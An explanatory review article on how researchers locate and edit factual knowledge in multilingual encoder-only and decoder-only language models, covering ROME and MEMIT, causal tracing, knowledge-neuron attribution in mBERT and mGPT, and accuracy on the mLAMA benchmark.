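# Where multilingual encoder-only and decoder-only language models store facts

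## Multilingual encoders, multilingual decoders, and what it means to locate a fact

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. In doing so, it also learns facts. For example, most models will continue "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". A multilingual model learns from text in dozens of languages and can often complete the same sentence in French or Hindi. These facts are spread somewhere among the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, and researchers have spent several years trying to find out where.

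One reason to locate facts in a language model is to correct or remove them by changing a few weights, since retraining a large model to fix one outdated or private fact is too expensive. In a multilingual model, the change would ideally hold in every language. Multilingual models come in two main designs, encoder-only (such as mBERT and XLM-R) and decoder-only (such as BLOOM, mGPT, XGLM and Llama). Beniwal, Nandagopan D and Singh (2024), in *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, reported "distinct knowledge localizations" in the two designs. How to interpret this finding depends on what "location" means, and the literature uses the word in several ways.

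### One sentence in two architectures

Encoder-only and decoder-only models are both transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. A mechanism called attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens, and the two designs differ in which other tokens it can use.

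In an encoder-only model, every token attends to the whole input. During training, the model learns to fill in hidden words in sentences. To ask it for the capital of Canada, one writes "The capital of Canada is ___", with a special mask token in the blank. The model answers by converting the final vector at that position into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The blank can be anywhere in the sentence, so "___ is the capital of Canada" works too.

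A decoder-only model is trained to predict the next token, and each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Given the input "The capital of Canada is", the model predicts the answer from the vector of the last token, "is". The vector for "Canada" contains information from "The capital of" but not from anything after "Canada".

Word order matters more to a decoder than to an encoder, because a decoder processes each word without access to the words after it. In "Canada's capital is", the decoder builds its vector for "Canada" before the word "capital" has appeared, so whatever the layers retrieve at that point has to be useful for any question about Canada. An encoder can use "capital" from its first layer. Hindi normally puts the sentence in the order "Canada's capital Ottawa is", so a decoder must produce the answer straight after "capital", with no verb in between. Differences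 in a decoder's behaviour across languages therefore partly reflect differences in word order.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of newer text generators that also fill masks using two-way attention, uses these triples to contrast next-token and mask-filling models. A next-token model exposes only p(o | s, r), the probability of the object given the subject and relation, while a mask-filling model exposes the probability of any part of the triple given any other part.

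### The layer as a memory

Each transformer layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention contributes, and m(l) is what the MLP contributes. Each layer adds both contributions to the vector, so later layers work on the sum of everything before them. Attention carries information between positions, while the MLP works on one position at a time, which makes the MLP a plausible source of facts that the prompt does not contain.

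*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a transformer's MLPs work as a memory made of keys and values. MLPs hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters. In each MLP, a first matrix expands the token's vector, usually to four times its width (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), then a simple non-linear function is applied and a second matrix projects the result back. Each hidden unit between the two matrices is a neuron. Its weights in the first matrix act as a key, which certain patterns in the text activate, and its weights in the second act as a value, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

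To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer English decoder with 4,096 neurons per layer, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the same word, while in layers 10 to 16 they were more often topics, such as television shows. This is good evidence that MLPs detect patterns, but weaker evidence that each neuron stores one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it.

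Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, dropped the neuron-by-neuron view and treated the whole second matrix as the memory. Call it W. Then

W k = v

where the key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject ("Canada"), and the value v is what the MLP adds to the stream there. One matrix can store a great many such pairs approximately, provided the keys are different enough.

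If that is how the memory works, one can rewrite an entry. Suppose someone wants the model to answer "Toronto". The method, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), starts from a chosen middle layer. It computes k by averaging the activations at "Canada" over many random lead-in texts. It then searches for a new value v∗ that makes the model answer "Toronto" when v∗ replaces the layer's output at "Canada", with a penalty for changing what the model takes Canada to be. Last, it changes W by the amount Δ that satisfies (W + Δ) k = v∗ while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible:

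Δ = (v∗ − W k) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying Δ by k cancels the fraction and leaves v∗ − W k, the difference the edit has to remove.

The successor method, MEMIT, comes from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, and writes thousands of facts at once. With so many new pairs an exact fit gives way to a least-squares compromise, (W + Δ) k ≈ v∗, with

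Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ stacks the new keys, R holds the gaps between wanted and current values, and C₀ stands for the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter English decoder). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, managed 21.0%.

Neither method was designed with several languages in mind, but the ROME formula already implies something about them. Let q be the key that the German word "Kanada" produces at the edited layer. The edit shifts the output for q by the same vector as for k, multiplied by

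kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k

The edit carries over to German almost fully when this ratio is close to 1 and hardly at all when it is close to 0. Transfer therefore depends first on how similar the two languages' keys are at the edited layer, and then on whether later layers can turn the shifted vector into the right German word.

*Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) surveys related research on the similarity between languages' representations, most of it on mBERT and XLM-R. The weaker of the two common definitions of alignment requires only that a word's nearest neighbour in the other language be its translation. A model can meet this definition and still have a ratio well below 1.

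### Depth and sharing

Much of this literature conflates two questions. The first is at what depth in the model a fact is stored. The second is whether the model uses the same components for that fact in several languages or separate components for each language.

Knowing which layer stores a fact does not tell us whether different languages use the same neurons for it, or vice versa. A 12-layer model might store Canada's capital in layer 9 for both English and Hindi, yet use entirely different neurons for each. Another might use the same neurons for all languages, in either a low layer or a high one. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced capital-city facts through four large decoders (Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B) and found them in similar layers whatever the language. Its conclusion that the models store facts in approximately the same parts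 is reasonable at the level of layers. But even the small model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 neurons in each layer, so two languages could store a fact in the same layer using mostly different neurons.

It is also ambiguous when an English edit fails to change the Hindi answer. The two languages may have separate representations of the fact, or they may share one that the edit missed because it was made in the wrong layer.

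The terminology is also confusing, because "language-independent" has been used for opposite findings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, use it for neurons that serve the same fact across languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, use it for a fact of which each language keeps its own copy. The terms "shared" and "separate" are less likely to be misread.

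### Four meanings of "located here"

When a study places a fact at some layer or neuron, it may mean any of the following.

- An edit works here: changing the weights at this place changes the answer.
- A gradient method credits these neurons: by its estimate, their activation raises the probability of the right answer. Researchers call the highest scorers knowledge neurons.
- Restoring this state brings the answer back: after damage to the input, putting one undamaged internal state back in place recovers the right answer (causal tracing).
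- The answer can be read out here: converting a vector from partway up the stack into word probabilities already yields "Ottawa".

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two of these four methods, causal tracing and editing, on 652 facts in GPT-J and found that they did not pick out the same places. For each fact, the team measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well a ROME edit worked there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was slightly negative.

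The residual stream may explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. Since every layer adds to the same running sum, a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing and editing test different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing follows the information during one run of the model, whereas an edit shows where changing the weights can change the output. The mismatch held for erasing facts as well as for replacing them, which matters to anyone hoping to find a fact in order to delete it.

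Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took the point further, though they studied truthfulness rather than individual facts. They started with 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, which a standard method had identified as encoding truthfulness. The best possible edit at those heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but the best possible edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often did too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own. A successful edit in one place is therefore very weak evidence that the place is special. Comparing several places with the same editor is better, because edits at some of them can fail, but the GPT-J results suggest that even those differences may not show where facts are stored.

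Gradient attribution has a different weakness, in that the neurons it credits may have more to do with producing a particular word than with storing a fact. The method had found neurons for facts like (Canada, capital, Ottawa) in BERT, the English forerunner of mBERT. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammar, and it worked just as well. It identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching such neurons off usually changed the probabilities only slightly and seldom changed which word was most probable.

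Reading answers out of middle layers is biased towards finding facts in the upper layers. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's value into a predicted word and compared it with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement then rose to 3.5%, far above chance. One explanation they offer is that the lower layers encode information in a different format from the output. If so, a readout could miss a fact that is already present in those layers.

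Niu and colleagues point to a contradiction in the English-language work, where Damai Dai's group placed facts in the upper layers in 2022 and Meng's group placed them in the middle layers. Dai's group applied gradient attribution to BERT, an encoder, while Meng's applied causal tracing to GPT models, which are decoders, so either the method or the architecture may have contributed to the contradiction. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used one method, causal tracing, on four models, including mask-filling ones, and found the same two sites of recall in all of them, with a weaker peak in the mask-fillers.

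### Test facts and test models

Studying a fact in several languages requires the same question in each. The usual source is mLAMA, which Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (*Multilingual LAMA*, 2021) built from an English collection of fill-in-the-blank tests. They machine-translated the sentence templates and looked up the names of people and places in Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. mLAMA covers 53 languages. The English part has 37,498 triples, but on average only 43% of the triples exist in a given language.

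mBERT tends to complete "X was born in ___" with a year when it can predict any token in its vocabulary, so Kassner and colleagues had it rank only candidates of the right type, in this case cities. Names that span several tokens need several blanks. For example, "Hamburg" is one token for mBERT, but the French "Hambourg" is two. To score a multi-token name, they averaged the log probabilities of its tokens. Restricting the candidates raised mean precision on multi-token answers from 0.03 to 0.17.

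By this measure, mBERT got 35.0% of answers right when asked in English. In 32 of the 53 languages, it scored less than 60% of what it scored in English on the same facts. When asked in Italian where something was created, it was biased towards answering Italy. Choosing the answer it gave most often across languages raised the score to 41.1%, so it got some facts right in other languages that it got wrong in English.

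However, a low score does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. Zhao and colleagues let mBERT choose its answers freely and measured a score of 1.34% for Japanese overall, but 15.34% on answers one token long. Templates such as "X plays ___ music" are also harder for decoders, which must answer before they reach "music". Localisation studies tend to keep only facts that the model already gets right, so their samples probably over-represent well-known facts.

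The table lists the main models that such studies use.

| Model | Design | Layers | Parameters | Languages | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | encoder-only | 12 | about 180 million | 104 | Wikipedia |
| XLM-R base | encoder-only | 12 | 270 million | 100 | filtered web text |
| XLM-R large | encoder-only | 24 | 550 million | 100 | filtered web text |
| BLOOM-560M | decoder-only | 24 | 560 million | 46 | ROOTS, a curated collection |
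| mGPT | decoder-only | 24 | 1.3 billion | 61 | Wikipedia and web text |
| XGLM-7.5B | decoder-only | 32 | 7.5 billion | 30 | web text |
| Llama-3.1-70B | decoder-only | 80 | 70 billion | 8 officially supported | mostly web text |

The mBERT row describes the version that preserves capital letters; the lower-case version, which *MPN* (2024) edits, covers 102 languages. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) adds EuroLLM, another decoder, and mT5, an encoder-decoder model. The number of layers varies widely between models. Layer 12 is the last layer of mBERT but the midpoint of BLOOM-560M, so depth comparisons between models use fractions of the stack.

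The encoders in the table are old. Encoders became less popular because they cannot generate text, although classification and search systems still rely on them. New multilingual encoders appeared in 2025, including EuroBERT, which covers 15 languages, and mmBERT, which has 22 layers. mmBERT was trained on 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025, *MMBERT*).

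## Tracing answers to individual neurons in mBERT and mGPT

Beniwal and colleagues based their report of "distinct knowledge localizations" on edits to whole blocks of layers. Such edits cannot show whether English and Chinese use the same neurons inside a block. Chen and colleagues used gradient attribution to study single neurons in mBERT and mGPT. They reported that knowledge neurons are at different depths in the two models, and that some neurons serve the same fact in both languages. The meaning of these results depends on how gradient attribution assigns credit to a neuron.

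### Integrated gradients in English BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues applied integrated gradients, a general technique for explaining neural networks, to single neurons in English BERT. The model has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron at the masked position by its effect on the probability of "Dublin".

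The gradient is the rate at which that probability changes as a neuron's activation changes. Measured only at the neuron's normal activation, it can mislead. If a neuron has already pushed the probability close to its maximum, a slightly stronger activation adds almost nothing, so the gradient is near zero even though the answer depends on the neuron. Integrated gradients instead add up the gradient all the way from zero to the normal activation:

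Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is x, and α runs from 0 to 1. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with a sum over 20 steps.

For a single neuron, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when the neuron is switched off. Measuring this directly would take 36,864 runs per prompt, one for each neuron. Gradients require less computation because one calculation covers many neurons. The reported time of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts suggests that the team scaled many neurons together. If so, each score is an estimate of one neuron's share of their joint effect.

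A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used several phrasings of each fact, 8.63 on average. For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected for at least about 70% of the phrasings, adjusting this percentage until the facts of a relation had between two and five neurons on average. The average they report, 4.13 neurons per fact, therefore partly reflects this adjustment and does not show that BERT needs only four neurons to store a fact.

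Most of the neurons lay in the topmost layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. Switching off neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by just 1.47%. Gradient attribution therefore finds neurons that matter to the answer, although the answer kept about 70% of its probability without them.

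### Adapting the method to both architectures

Chen and colleagues replaced the zero starting point, which they considered a poor fit for different architectures. Their formula starts from a baseline activation w′:

Attr(w) = (w̄ − w′) × ∫₀¹ [∂P(w′ + α(w̄ − w′)) / ∂w] dα

To get w′, they replace one word of the question with a token that carries little information, and record the neuron's activation on the altered question. They use the mask token for mBERT and the end-of-text token for mGPT. They repeat this for every word, add up the neuron's scores, and divide by the total for all neurons in its layer.

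The two replacements are not equivalent, because mask tokens routinely appeared mid-sentence in mBERT's training, whereas end-of-text tokens normally appear only between texts in a decoder's training. This choice of replacement tokens could account for part of any difference between mBERT and mGPT.

The next step is to set a threshold for each language k:

T(k) = τ(k) × (highest score in language k)

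The factor τ(k) varies by language because the scores differ between languages. Neurons that score above the threshold in a language are its knowledge neurons, and those that score above the threshold in every language are shared.

As a toy example, take the fact (Canada, capital, Ottawa) and a neuron C. Its activation is 2.0 on the full English question and 0.5 when the mask token replaces "Canada". Suppose that in four steps from 0.5 to 2.0 the gradients are 0.24, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.16. Their average is 0.20, and 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30, so C gets credit for raising the probability of "Ottawa" by about 30 percentage points. After the same calculation for the other words, the summing and the dividing, suppose five neurons have these scores:

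| Neuron | Layer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | 7 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | 11 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| D | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| E | 12 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

With a factor of 0.4 for English, the threshold is 0.16, and B, C and D pass. With a factor of 0.5 for Chinese, the threshold is 0.10, and C, D and E pass, so the shared neurons are C and D. Using the English threshold for both languages would leave only D. Lowering only the English factor, to 0.1, would add E to C and D. The number of shared neurons therefore depends on the thresholds as well as on the model.

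### Where the neurons lie

The knowledge neurons for English and Chinese lie mainly in the last layers of mBERT, but in the early, middle and last layers of mGPT. The neurons that the two languages share are mostly in the last one or two layers of both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that mBERT encodes high-level features in its last layers, while mGPT refines them gradually from layer to layer. They also suggest that a fact common to several languages is a high-level feature that only the last layers can encode.

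The scoring method allows other explanations. Each neuron's score is divided by the total for its layer, so the scores in every layer add up to 1. Neurons therefore pass the threshold more easily in a layer where a few of them hold most of the credit than in one that contributes more in total but spreads the credit over thousands. The depth profiles may show where credit is concentrated rather than which layers matter most. The intersection also favours the highest-scoring neurons, since a neuron has to pass two thresholds. If scores are highest near the output, the shared neurons will tend to be there too, even if the two languages also share weaker neurons in the middle of the model.

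Chen and colleagues also found pairs of "degenerate" neurons. Switching off either neuron in a pair barely affects the answer, but switching off both sharply lowers the answer's probability. Scoring neurons one at a time underrates these pairs because either neuron can compensate for the loss of the other. The pairs also appeared in English-only BERT and GPT-2, so they are not simply a by-product of storing a fact once per language.

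### The success ratio

To test the neurons they had found, Chen and colleagues switched them off or amplified them and measured how far the probability of the right answer moved. They compared this with the movement for a randomly chosen fact of a different type:

success ratio = (change in the edited fact ÷ change in the unrelated fact) when suppressing + the same ratio when enhancing

An edit that moved every fact equally would score 1 + 1 = 2, so a score of 2, rather than 0, means the edit had no precision.

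| Neurons edited | mBERT, English | mBERT, Chinese | mGPT, English | mGPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found with the zero baseline | 3.944 | 5.579 | 5.207 | 5.439 |
| Found with the new baselines | 4.035 | 10.285 | 5.603 | 7.859 |
| Shared by English and Chinese | 2.359 | 7.175 | 2.542 | 8.868 |
| The other language's only | 2.139 | 2.292 | 2.400 | 2.350 |
| Each language's, in turn | 3.800 | 4.092 | 4.285 | 3.654 |

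The new baselines improved the ratio greatly for Chinese but only slightly for English. Editing one language's neurons and testing the other language gave ratios barely above 2, so those edits affected the intended fact only slightly more than an unrelated one.

Editing the shared neurons worked very well in Chinese but poorly in English, where it scored 2.359 in mBERT and 2.542 in mGPT. These scores mean that the edited fact moved only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as an unrelated one. Editing the two languages in turn worked much better in English, scoring 3.800 and 4.285. The paper's discussion doesn't address this result, and reports that editing in turn scored 42.97% lower in mBERT and 58.80% lower in mGPT without saying that both figures are for Chinese. If the shared neurons held a single copy of each fact for both languages, editing them should also have worked well in English.

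The ratio also hides the size of the effect. Changes of 0.4% in the edited fact and 0.1% in the unrelated one give the same ratio as changes of 40% and 10%, and the ratio can be very large simply because the unrelated fact barely changed. This matters most when a model is weak. Chen and colleagues argue that the method can find the right neurons even when the right answer has a low probability, because it calculates gradients for that answer whatever the model would have predicted. But if the model does not store the fact, the neurons it returns can only be ones that make a certain word more likely.

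### Storage or readout

A neuron can score highly because it supplies a fact, or because it helps turn a fact into a word after earlier layers have retrieved it. The method does not distinguish these cases well, and parts of it favour neurons near the output. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the masked position, so if BERT retrieves the capital at the word "Ireland" and attention then carries it to the blank, the scores leave out the contribution of the neurons that retrieved it. A neuron in the last layer also adds its value almost directly to the vector that becomes the word probabilities, whereas later layers can weaken or offset what a neuron in layer 3 contributes.

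Their method of changing a fact also fits the readout explanation. For each knowledge neuron, they subtracted the vector for the old answer word from the neuron's value and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer then ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. If a neuron is close to the output, adding a word's vector to its value can make the model produce that word, whether or not the neuron stored the fact.

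The shared neurons are harder to explain as simple readout, because English and Chinese usually write the answer with different tokens. A neuron that only promoted the English word "Ottawa" would not raise the probability of the Chinese name. But a shared neuron could promote the names of capitals in general. The success ratio cannot rule this out, because the unrelated fact is always of a different type, and Dai and colleagues found that facts with the same relation do share neurons. Comparing Canada's capital with France's would be a stricter test.

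### The critique by Niu and colleagues

Niu and colleagues doubt that such neurons store knowledge at all. They used the same method to find neurons for grammar in BERT, and these were in the topmost layers, as were the neurons for facts. If the method locates both grammar and facts in an encoder's last layers, finding neurons for facts there is weak evidence that those layers are a special store of facts.

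Their lists of neurons are also relevant to the decoder result, although they do not make this point. For one test of agreement between words like "that" and the following noun, they list 30 neurons in GPT-2, a 12-layer English decoder, and 21 of them are in the first layer. The BERT neurons for the same test are in the upper layers. A difference in depth like the one between mBERT and mGPT can therefore appear even when the test does not involve facts. Not all decoders show this pattern. In LLaMA-2, 14 of the 17 neurons listed for this test were in the last two layers.

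Niu and colleagues also objected that the edits are weak. Switching off the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, they cite another team's tests on two larger models, in which the knowledge-neuron edit produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. The neurons also tracked which words tend to appear together more closely than they tracked grammatical rules. Switching off the "plural" neuron made "scattered" less likely, a word that is not grammatically plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

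They extended the criticism to ROME, the editing method that rewrites one MLP matrix. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Much of this criticism is convincing, but a neuron may help store a fact even if editing it has little effect. If several neurons can produce the same answer, removing some of them may change little. An edit can also fail the tests on reversed sentences and synonyms because the model stores several associations that a person would regard as one fact. The critique still rules out the simplest version of the idea, in which each fact sits in a few neurons that the model uses however the question is worded.

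### One fact, several phrasings

In *Knowledge Localization*, the Chinese Academy of Sciences team that studied mBERT and mGPT accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that assigning each fact to fixed neurons is too rigid (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024). They kept neurons as their unit of study because these are easy to test and use. For each fact, they located the neurons for several English phrasings in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, and calculated what share appeared for more than one phrasing.

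In LLaMA3-8b, three attribution methods all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. For those facts, only about 3% of the neurons were identified for more than one phrasing. The share of inconsistent facts was 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 42% in GPT-2. In LLaMA3-8b, erasing the neurons for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact had little effect on other phrasings, with a score of 0.04 out of 1. Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on ordinary text.

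The team's explanation is that the neurons are tied more to the question than to the fact, and that attention selects them. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the question's knowledge neurons became less active, while the activation of other neurons changed little.

If two English phrasings of a fact use mostly different neurons, then finding different neurons for English and Chinese does not show that the model keeps two copies of the fact. A small overlap between languages, such as Zhao and colleagues examine in mBERT, is evidence of separate copies only if it is well below the overlap between phrasings in one language.

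### More languages and larger decoders

In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, the same team (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to seven languages. They criticised the earlier study for using only two languages and one phrasing per language. Their data set has 7,849 facts from eight relations, with more than 170,000 questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Finnish and Hungarian. The language model Claude 3 Opus wrote the rephrased questions.

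Their method, MATRICE, replaces the strict intersection with a score that rewards consistency. For each neuron and language it calculates

s = α₁ × (mean score across phrasings) − α₂ × (standard deviation across phrasings)

It then rescales these values and combines them across languages in the same way, as a weighted mean minus a weighted standard deviation, so a neuron can count as shared even if it scores somewhat low in one language. The printed formula rescales each neuron's seven language scores to run from 0 to 1, which would erase the difference between a neuron with large scores and one with tiny scores. The paper's step-by-step description suggests that the team meant to rescale within each language instead.

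Removing the step that accounts for different phrasings reduced the neurons' effect more than removing the step that accounts for different languages. The neurons had 82.5% to 86.5% of their full effect without the phrasing step, depending on the model, and 90.5% to 93.5% without the language step.

All four models (mBERT, mGPT, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b) had many shared neurons in the last few layers. mBERT had few in the early layers and the share grew with depth, while the three decoders also had some in the early and middle layers. The encoder and decoders therefore differed again, but the result for mGPT changed. In the earlier analysis, which used the intersection, its shared neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers. Where "shared" neurons appear in a model thus depends partly on how a study defines sharing.

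Cao and colleagues then used the shared neurons to replace facts, editing in English and testing in all seven languages. The table gives the averages in per cent.

| Model | New answer given: MATRICE neurons | New answer given: intersected neurons | New answer given: random neurons | Unrelated answers unchanged: MATRICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 51.14 | 35.86 | 32.86 | 8.46 |
| mGPT | 58.79 | 41.22 | 37.77 | 9.73 |
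| LLaMA2-7b | 67.60 | 47.40 | 43.44 | 11.19 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 71.72 | 50.29 | 46.08 | 11.87 |

In the last column, roughly nine out of ten unrelated answers changed after an edit, which undermines the success in the other columns. Cao and colleagues explain that a high success rate in several languages requires editing many neurons, which damages other facts. Editing random neurons also produced the new answer in up to 46.08% of cases, probably because adding the new word's vector to enough neurons makes the model give that word as the answer to almost anything. MATRICE chooses neurons better than chance, but the edits change far too many other answers to show that those neurons hold one particular fact.

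Oddly, for three of the four models, the intersected neurons have exactly the same average success for erasing facts as for replacing them (35.86, 47.40 and 50.29), although the scores for individual languages differ. This is a reason not to put much weight on small differences in these tables.

In another test, the team doubled the activation of shared neurons on questions the models had answered wrongly in Finnish, Hungarian, Korean and Japanese. In one Finnish case, LLaMA3-8b then answered 45% of these questions correctly. This fits the idea that a model can hold a fact that it fails to express in a weaker language. However, the attribution method needs the right answer to find the neurons, so boosting them partly feeds the model the answer.

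A study that did not use gradients found the shared neurons elsewhere. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, counted how often neurons were active on about 100,000 factual sentences in English and in Chinese translation, and kept the most frequently active ones in each language. The neurons on both lists were most numerous in the middle layers and the last layer. The middle peak was at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-7B. However, frequent activity across thousands of sentences is weak evidence that a neuron stores any particular fact, and in BERT the neurons that Dai and colleagues chose for high activation had almost no effect on the answer.

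Some of the neurons that languages share may be tied to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to a single fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used English prompts on a 7-billion-parameter decoder to find 3,000 neurons for each of several relations. Switching off a relation's neurons lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested. Neurons like these could appear in both the English and Chinese results for every capital city without storing any particular capital.

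The importance of shared neurons may also vary between generations of models. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compared the effects of switching off neurons shared by several languages and neurons used by only one. The damage was similar in early decoders such as LLaMA-1-7B, but in recent ones losing the shared neurons did far more harm. These results concern general language ability, not single facts, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying findings from mGPT or LLaMA2 to newer models.

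Researchers still use knowledge neurons despite the criticism. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that specific neurons store a fact, and ranks neurons by their contribution to each token of the answer. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares Dai and colleagues' method with other localisation techniques. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for studying "features", patterns that can span many neurons. It uses Chen and colleagues' multilingual method as its neuron-level comparison because that method located neurons more precisely than the alternatives.

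A more direct test of storage is to put information in a known place and see whether a method finds it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a team led by Chang trained a small set of weights to memorise chosen text, then tried several localisation methods, including integrated gradients. The team also tested whether removing the neurons each method identified would erase text a model had memorised naturally. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the promising methods were those derived from network pruning, which search for parts a network can do without, but removing the neurons they found often damaged other memorised text as well.

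## How far languages share facts inside multilingual encoders

Chen and colleagues looked for mBERT neurons that serve a fact in both English and Chinese, and found most of them in the last layers. Zhao and colleagues widened the comparison to 30 languages. They also asked where mBERT had learned each fact, since a model might answer a question in Albanian using something it had read only in English. They describe three ways in which an encoder can hold a fact that it gets right in several languages:

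- Separate: each language has its own neurons for the fact.
- Shared: the languages use the same neurons, and each language's training text contained the fact.
- Transferred: the languages use the same neurons, but the training text in some of them lacked the fact.

Readers of the paper should remember that its "language-independent" facts are the separate ones.

### Accuracy in 53 languages

To find known facts for comparing neurons, Zhao and colleagues put the mLAMA questions to mBERT and XLM-R large in 53 languages. They gave the models as many mask tokens as the right answer needs and let them fill the masks with anything in their vocabularies. mBERT got 19.07% right in English. Kassner and colleagues measured 35.0% because they restricted the candidates. Zhao and colleagues also used a more lenient count, in which they tried every answer length that occurs for a relation and accepted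 extra tokens around the right answer, such as "popular airport" for "airport".

| Language | mBERT, exact (%) | mBERT, lenient (%) | XLM-R, exact (%) | XLM-R, lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.07 | 22.57 | 17.08 | 21.17 |
| Indonesian | 18.15 | 22.43 | 13.99 | 19.23 |
| French | 12.68 | 20.18 | 7.79 | 13.81 |
| Afrikaans | 12.05 | 14.47 | 8.17 | 10.09 |
| Chinese | 6.51 | 11.95 | 4.05 | 5.91 |
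| Hindi | 2.95 | 5.63 | 3.78 | 6.61 |
| Japanese | 1.34 | 4.85 | 4.78 | 5.26 |
| Thai | 0.49 | 0.65 | 2.75 | 4.26 |
| Average of 53 | 8.85 | 11.84 | 6.88 | 9.52 |

The amount of training text explains only part of this spread. Of five measures of Wikipedia's size, the volume of article abstracts tracked mBERT's accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.51. Accuracy tended to be lower where answers had more tokens, with a correlation of −0.81 in mBERT and −0.74 in XLM-R. Based on the squared correlations for mBERT, text volume alone could account for about 26% of the variation in accuracy, and token count alone for about 66%. The two factors overlap, though, because tokenisers tend to split words into more pieces in languages that were scarce in their training text.

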